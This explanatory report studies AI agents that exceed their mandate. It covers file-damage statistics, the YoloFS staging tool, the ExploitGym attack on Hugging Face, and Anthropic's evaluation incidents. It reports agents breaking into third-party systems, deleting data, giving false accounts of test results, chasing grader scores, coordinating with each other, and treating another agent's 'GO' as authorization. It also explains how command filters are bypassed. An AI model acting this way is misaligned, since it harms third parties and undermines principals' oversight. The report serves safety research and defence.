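An agent can easily miss this if it considers only whether to delete the data today or keep it for a year. It then compares an average loss of $500 from deletion with $1,200 for storage, and deletes. If it also considers keeping the data for one month and then deciding, it should wait. The value of being able to wait is $400, the difference between the best choice with this option and the best choice without it.

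According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If nobody will find out whether the data is needed, keeping it for a second month only adds to the storage bill. An agent that postpones a decision should therefore name the event it is waiting for, such as the end of an audit. The OECD also notes that spending can be irreversible, for example when somebody buys equipment that has only one use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the environmental idea relates to a similar one in the theory of business investment, where a firm may gain by delaying a factory it could not resell.

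Keeping things can also be risky. If a customer has asked a company to delete personal records, the longer the company keeps them, the more time someone has to steal them.

### 290 reports of damaged files

The most systematic evidence on the harm agents do to files comes from Zhong and colleagues, who presented their study at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems. They collected 290 public reports from between February 2024 and March 2026:

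- 205 came from fault reports on GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities.
- Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other harnesses for 35.

The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the remaining 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack the system, and 83 weaknesses, which were flaws with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. This is a reasonable way to handle so many reports, although people who start from a suggested label may accept it too readily.

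The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each leaves out cases where the value was unknown. Losses were unrecoverable in 40% of cases, including 23% that were total and 17% that were partial. Another 29% of cases took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

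Some of the mistakes were small. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but that character is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory. Another agent copied 110 sensitive legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies were empty too. Opening one copy before deleting anything would have revealed the problem.

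In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a false statement alone doesn't show that a model intended to deceive. Among users, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% never noticed, mostly in security researchers' demonstrations of silent theft. A principal therefore can't rely on the agent to report harm, and a user who is away overnight can't notice it until they return.

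Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. Many reports had more than one:

| Source | Reports | Main causes, with the number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Pursued the wrong goal (76), did more than asked (50), ignored instructions (38), lost instructions when the harness shortened the history (28), used a tool incorrectly (27), followed an attacker's instructions (21) |
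| Harness | 218 | Fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130), restrictions that shell commands bypassed (77), filters that missed a command's effects (52), sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left files exposed (41) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80), saw prompts that didn't show the effects (31) |

Many of the harness failures come from the same loophole that lets a subagent without a file-editing tool change files by running commands. If the harness blocks the delete command, "rm", an agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. To prevent this, a filter on command text would have to list every way to delete a file.

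Like Khan's catalogue, the study can't show how often things go wrong. The sample is heavily biased towards bad outcomes, because people rarely report damage that they repaired quickly. Suppose that agents damage files 10,000 times, and users repair the damage in 9,900 cases without telling anyone. The other 100 cases are reported publicly, and in 40 of them the files can't be recovered. A study of those reports would find that 40% of damage is permanent, when the true figure is 0.4%. The study also can't show which product is most dangerous, since a popular harness with a busy public fault tracker will collect more reports than an obscure one.

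The bias probably also inflates the harness's share of the causes. Most reports came from GitHub, where users tell developers about software faults, and 83 of the 290 described a flaw that hadn't demonstrably harmed anyone.

### Letting the agent work on a copy

If a harness can't tell from a command what it will do, it can let the command run and look at the result before making it permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to do this. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files:

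1. When an agent's command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the real file alone. This is called staging. The agent sees the staged version, so it can continue as if the change were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot, a record of the state of the files at that moment. It then shows the agent a list of everything the command created, changed or deleted.
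3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was itself a mistake.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Staging can't protect a secret, because reading a file can't be undone. YoloFS therefore blocks access to some locations until the user answers a prompt, such as whether the agent may read a particular key. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file that applies to every command. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads from their home directory.

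Copying every file after every command would be slow, so YoloFS copies a file only when the agent changes it and records each snapshot as a marker in a log of changes. In a realistic test on the Linux source code, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. A program for checking code deleted some of it, for example. They also used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or moving a file, to find out whether the protection got in the way:

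| Set-up | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on routine tasks | User interventions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8, left it staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

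The two Claude Code rows are the fairest comparison because both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody told the agent to look for damage. It had only the list of changed files, which was usually enough. Codex asked for permission because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its request showed the command but not the hidden damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

The result is strong evidence that agents can correct mistakes they can see, but the tasks were easier than real work. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. Each build of a large program might change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion among them could go unnoticed.

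The three tasks where the agent didn't undo the damage are more worrying. In one, a script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original folder. The agent noticed this but took it for a normal part of the job. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings as the expected result of an installation or a repair. Grigorev's agent made a similar mistake when it chose a command that seemed to fit the clean-up. In such cases, staging helps only if the user reads the changes before committing them. The table's figure of 0.4 interventions per task excludes this final review, so the user's total effort is higher.

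Staging also makes other people wait to use the work. If an agent changes a price list at noon and its principal reviews the changes at six, the sales team works from the old prices all afternoon. The delay hardly matters for a draft report, but delaying a repair to a broken website could do more harm than staging prevents.

Rolling back can also remove good changes along with the bad one. If an agent corrupts a shop's database at 9 a.m. and somebody restores the 8:59 version at noon, the restored database lacks three hours of orders. Restoring a Railway backup also removes any newer backups. It is therefore wise to copy the damaged database before restoring, so that somebody can recover the missing orders.

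### What no rollback reaches

Staging works because nobody else has acted on the change yet. Once an action reaches another person or another company's computers, undoing it depends on that person or company.

YoloFS would not have staged the PocketOS deletion, for example, because that happened on Railway's servers. But it might have prevented the deletion if the key was in the user's home directory outside the project, because by default it would have prompted the user before letting the agent read the key. The agent could have read the key without a prompt if it was in the project folder.

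Publication is especially hard to reverse. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, believing that this was part of a simulation. The package was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stole credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. Removing a package from PyPI stops new downloads but does not help computers that have already run it.

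A message can't be withdrawn after somebody has acted on it either. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website. Anthropic found the incident in late September and told the police in October. Police said the site had flagged the tip as spam and investigators never received it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

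Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but the impact was small because of a spam filter and some empty fields. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, a correction in October would not have recovered the lost time.

The harm from a leaked key depends heavily on how fast its owner replaces it. Replacing it takes minutes, and if nobody has used it by then, the harm is close to zero. If a thief copies a customer database first, the new key protects only the data the thief has not yet taken.

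Principals can delay some outward actions the way YoloFS delays changes to files. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a company can schedule its agent's payments for the next morning. With 200 routine invoices, a one-day delay does almost no harm and gives somebody a chance to notice a payment with an extra zero. But if an agent is trying to buy the last seat on a flight, the seat may be gone by morning, so the principal has to accept the risk or be available to approve the purchase.

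## Why do agents go beyond what the principal meant?

Suppose an agent has to finish a sales report, but the database with the figures is locked. It finds a colleague's password in a shared folder, logs in and completes the report. The principal never meant it to use somebody else's password. There are three common explanations for why an agent might do so anyway.

The instructions may have left a gap. Nobody mentioned passwords, so the agent took whatever it could reach as permitted.

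Agents may go beyond what the principal meant because training rewarded them for getting past obstacles. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A model that scored well after working around a locked database is therefore more likely to work around another one.

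Or the agent may pursue something other than the principal's goal, such as a high score. It would then use the password because it expects a grader to reward a finished report, even if it knows the principal would object.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the situation | Gap in the instructions | Trained persistence | Seeking a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear prohibition | Stops the behaviour | Helps, but may fail when the agent is stuck | Works if the agent expects the grader to enforce it |
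| Permission to give up | Makes little difference | Helps a lot | Helps if giving up scores no worse than failing |
| The grader and the principal want different things | Agent sides with the principal | No clear prediction | Agent sides with the grader |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. Gaps in instructions clearly matter, since dev112's brief never mentioned the metered service that the Codex session used. But they don't explain every case, because agents ignored instructions they had been given in 38 of the 290 reports of damaged files.

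### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness to exploit. The agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 communicated with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

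The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reconstructed the following events:

1. On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could not reveal the flag. It left a request for help in a software service that many agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
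2. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They began to look for ways to make a calculated flag seem legitimate.
3. An agent with a large remaining budget started assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.
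4. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, where many hoped to find out how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board joined in.
5. Early on July 12, many of the runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

No person assigned the agents this shared project, and it achieved nothing even by their own standard. The grader in use never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents could therefore have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they had calculated.

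### What the agents appeared to want

METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. Most had several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
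| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This makes the exact counts uncertain, but 97 out of 100 is high enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the main finding.

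Under the task instructions, only the specified weakness counted, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, so a gap in the instructions does not explain this behaviour well. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to.

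Instructions may still have mattered. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions its customers get. Because both changed together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from telling the agents to stay within bounds.

The evidence for trained persistence is stronger. OpenAI's technical report on the incident notes that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

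$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the website had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

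Some of the agents seem to have been pursuing a score. They reasoned constantly about the scorer, and many already had the right flag when they attacked Hugging Face. The agent that first proposed a risky experiment on the scorer deleted its own version minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have made it fail its task.

But other agents did risk their own tasks, or end their runs early, to gather information for the group. They often believed they had already lost their chance of passing, in which case they had little to lose. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

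OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to agents outside their team. The models also adopted each other's goals too easily. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

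Anthropic's incidents are simpler, because each run involved a single agent. A partner company built cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. In seven runs, models attacked the systems of real organisations.

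Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, blamed the set-up more than the models. By this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that conclusion, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

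The new assessment relies mostly on reruns, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, changed something in its history and recorded what the model did next. Other models graded most of the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

The behavior of **Claude Opus 4.7** comes closest to being explained by a simple gap in the instructions. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional company's. In unmodified reruns, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of those cases were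 harmless reading. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, is a more worrying case. During the run, the model clearly labelled only about 1% of the evidence it saw as real, but separate copies that saw the same evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In reruns of the point where the model settled on its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real made it acknowledge this possibility more often, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before.

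An explicit statement worked better. When one added line said outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Anthropic also tried adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
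|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A gap in the instructions alone would not produce this pattern, because a rule that fills the gap should still apply three turns later. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions influence it more than the instruction does. These reruns began in the middle of misconduct, so a rule given at the start of a run might work better. Still, a principal who states a limit once and leaves the agent running overnight has reason to worry that the agent will stop following it.

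An internal research model was supposed to attack a computer. When that computer shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack on its own.

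In July, Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. But when it restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it would end within 100 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

If the decisions are strongly correlated instead, the model might continue until its run ends. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

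Permission to give up made a much bigger difference. In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When reruns started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. This permission therefore works best if the agent has it before it starts improvising.

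An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, which it believed was part of the exercise.

### How training changes the behaviour

Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause, but one decision during training probably contributed. The company had developed training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, so Anthropic released that version.

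Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider range of such tasks. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1. The usability problem was still real, because an agent that gives up too readily leaves work undone, and its principal will soon look for a more persistent one.

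Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack. Anthropic had deliberately trained another version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. This is good evidence that training can cause this behaviour. It is unclear from this test whether the altered model had learned to get past obstacles or to seek high scores, because reward hacking involves both.

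### Does the model side with its grader?

Graders mostly reward what users want, so a model that seeks a high score usually acts like one that serves its user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by making what the grader rewards differ from what the user wants.

It would not be enough to teach a model that its grader likes short answers and then see whether its answers get shorter. The model might be pleasing the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like short answers. The experiment therefore teaches the model that the grader wants one thing and that its users or developers want another:

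1. The researchers produce made-up documents that present both preferences as facts.
2. They train the model further on these documents. The model then has the beliefs without any mention of them in the prompt, which makes it less likely to notice that it is being tested.
3. They give the model tasks and see whose preference it follows.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader at the expense of its users. However, o3 is now an old model, and the run included no safety training, so the result can't show how strong the tendency is in the agents people use today.

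*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) explains mathematically why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. Spread over ten tasks, that gives 1,000 attempts per task, which is plenty for the model to learn a trick that works only on that task. Spread over 1,000 tasks, it gives ten attempts per task, which leaves little chance to learn such a trick. But a strategy that works across tasks, such as working out what the grader checks and doing that, can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts.

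"Do what the user meant" is also a general strategy, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. But on faulty tasks, such as the one with the social media post, only an agent that ignores the intended limits gets the reward. So if the prediction is right, varied training makes it more important to find and repair faulty tasks. Varied training is still useful because it also helps models cope with unfamiliar work.

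### The argument that any goal calls for resources

According to an older argument, agents will overreach even if nobody trains them to. Money, computing power and access are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took care to prevent it, the robot would seek more computing power to play better, and it would resist being switched off because it couldn't win games while off.

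Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this into a theorem. A simple case conveys the idea. Suppose an agent can reach $k$ final outcomes if it stops now, and $m$ others only if it first acquires some resource. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one that the agent's goal ranks highest, the chance that the agent does best by acquiring the resource is

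$$\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of four outcomes, and one is available now while three need a resource, the chance that it prefers one that needs the resource is 75%. The chance rises to 99% if 99 outcomes need the resource and one doesn't. The agent doesn't have to value the resource itself to seek it, because having it makes more outcomes possible.

The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that the assumptions describe real agents. The theorem counts possible goals as if somebody had drawn one without favouring any outcome, whereas developers try to train particular goals into a model. An agent trained to finish cheaply and stop is exactly the kind of case that such a count treats as rare. The theorem also concerns agents that choose the best possible course of action, which current models don't. (Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to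 some decision-makers that fall short of this.)

Another objection is that acquiring resources takes effort and can be risky. An agent that has to rename a file gains nothing from a second server. The argument that agents will seek resources is most convincing when the goal is open-ended, such as "Improve this codebase", or very hard to reach, such as passing an impossible security test, and when the agent can take resources without being stopped.

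The incidents support a modest version of the argument. Mythos 5 needed an account to upload its package, an email address to open the account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The task can explain this search without assuming that the model valued money for its own sake. At Hugging Face, 66 of the 100 agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might be useful to the group.

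Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that agents will accumulate resources and resist shutdown whatever their goal. Agents at OpenAI volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. Anthropic's research model gave up its task as soon as it had permission, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up its task eight times. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents.

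The simpler explanations fit better. A gap in the instructions accounts for most of what Opus 4.7 did, and trained persistence on impossible tasks accounts for much of the rest. The pursuit of a score probably played a part at OpenAI, but we can't tell how large a part from the agents' written reasoning, because a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. The agents took resources as a means to narrow ends, but this still matters because the companies they broke into suffered the same intrusion regardless of the motive.

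### Agents that pay for their own operation

An agent that could earn money and buy its own computing power would no longer depend on its principal's budget. None of these incidents involved such an agent, and several conditions would have to hold at once for one to exist.

The agent would need a steady income greater than its costs. A machine that costs $4 an hour costs $96 a day. If the agent sold small programming jobs for $10 and refunded one customer in five, it would keep an average of $8 per job and need 12 sales a day to pay for the machine. Capable agents can do work worth far more than that, so finding customers and keeping their trust may be harder than doing the jobs.

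It would also need a way to hold and spend the money, and banks and many online services check customers' identities. Mythos 5 failed at a much smaller version of this problem when it never managed to pay for a phone number and had to find a free email service instead.

The agent would also need a model to run on. If it used a commercial model, the provider could cut it off by closing one account. It could avoid this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but it would have to rent suitable machines and keep them working. The Hugging Face agents relied partly on computers they had broken into, and they lost access when the owners shut them out. Some of the agents still running noticed this and waited.

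Finally, the agent would need a reason to keep going after its task was over. Training might produce one by accident, or a person could give it one by telling it to run an online shop, pay its own bills from the profits and never stop. The second may be more likely, because the person could also open the bank account and sign the rental contract.

A spending cap on the principal's account would not stop an agent that spends its own income. The principal would have to close the accounts the agent uses for money, machines and the model, which is possible only if the principal controls those accounts or can persuade the companies that do.

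## Would approving each step help, and what can replace it?

A person who has to approve each step can in principle stop an agent from overreaching, whatever the cause. dev112 would presumably have refused a request to take the app's key and spend money with it. But Grigorev saw his agent propose the "destroy" command and let it continue, because the agent's reason sounded logical. Per-step approval works only if each request includes enough information to judge it and people have time to do so.

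### What 400 approvals cost

Approving 400 consequential actions in a run takes 100 minutes if a person spends 15 seconds on each. That is a realistic pace, since Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median of 16.3 seconds for an ordinary approval prompt. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps, the median was 33 or 39 seconds, depending on the layout. At that pace, 400 approvals take roughly four hours.

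The agent also has to wait for the person to notice each request. If that takes two minutes on average, the waits add up to more than 13 hours, and a request that arrives at 11 p.m. can hold up the work until morning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that approvals defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

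### What a request leaves out

A request usually shows the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run "make clean && make", a standard way to remove a program's old build files and build it again. A separate file in the project, the Makefile, determines what the command deletes. The request looks the same in a project where the command deletes only the build folder and in one where it deletes the source code and its entire history.

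The problem gets worse as agents do more complex work, because an agent can write a 300-line program and then ask to run it with a two-word command. The person approving the command has to read the program to know what it does, and 15 seconds isn't enough time.

A request can also look harmless to someone who doesn't know what came before it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

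### How people handle requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among developers who carefully checked an agent's code, 61% did this. Of the developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem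 to explain it.

Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Companies that sell agents can see what users click. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many of them click reflexively. That may be true, but the 97% is weak evidence for it, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI has an AI reviewer that doesn't get tired, and it still approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

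To measure attention, somebody has to know which requests people should have refused. Three experiments planted such requests:

- Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command.
- Hossain and colleagues had each participant judge 12 requests, six of them unsafe.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

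| Experiment | Reviewers | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that explains the combined effect | 20 volunteers | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 59.6% |

The figures differ partly because some tests included more bad requests than others. In the two smaller experiments, at least a third of the requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session. Bad requests are probably even rarer in ordinary work, so 13.6% may be the most realistic figure, although the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Some of Yan's participants may also have welcomed the overreach, since 30 of the 34 let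 the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so the main reason can't be approval fatigue, the often-blamed tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

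Better information may help more than fewer interruptions. Hossain and colleagues found that unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 32.5% when each prompt showed the exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps, even though the number of prompts stayed the same. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the harmless actions, which reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10. That group stopped 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the group asked to approve every action.

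A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and the group stopped only about 40% of all overreach.

Whether approving each step is worthwhile depends heavily on these rates. Suppose an unsupervised run loses $1,000 on average to mistakes, and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. Approving 400 requests costs $100. It saves $136 if the reviewer prevents 13.6% of the losses, and $450 if they prevent 45%. The $136 saving would probably not also cover the cost of the delay.

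### Approving a plan

The principal can read and approve a plan once before the agent starts, instead of approving 400 actions. This catches misunderstandings while they are easy to fix. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command.

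People also seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of the requests. Part of that gap may exist because rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different design.

A plan can't include decisions that the agent hasn't made yet. A plan for Grigorev's clean-up might have read "remove the duplicate machines", which was what he wanted. The danger came from the command that the agent chose later. A harness can require a new approval when the agent departs from the plan, but agents depart from plans in small ways all the time, so it needs a way to tell which departures matter.

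### Approving only at a boundary

Another option is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and involve a person only when it tries to reach outside. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for network access. Codex may contact expected sites, can't contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Asking for approval only when an action needs to leave the sandbox removes most of the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. At that rate, a run of 400 actions produces about 29 requests, which take about seven minutes to review at 15 seconds each. These requests are also worth reviewing because a rollback can't undo a message or payment that has left the sandbox.

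Boundary approval, which requires permission only when an agent acts outside its sandbox, doesn't prevent damage inside the sandbox, such as a deleted project folder, so it works best with snapshots or backups. It also doesn't prevent harm through channels that are already permitted. For example, if the auditor's address is on the approved list, the agent can send the raw invoices there without requesting approval.

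Boundaries also tend to widen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products and points out that each click on "always allow" extends what the agent may do, and nothing later reduces it. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

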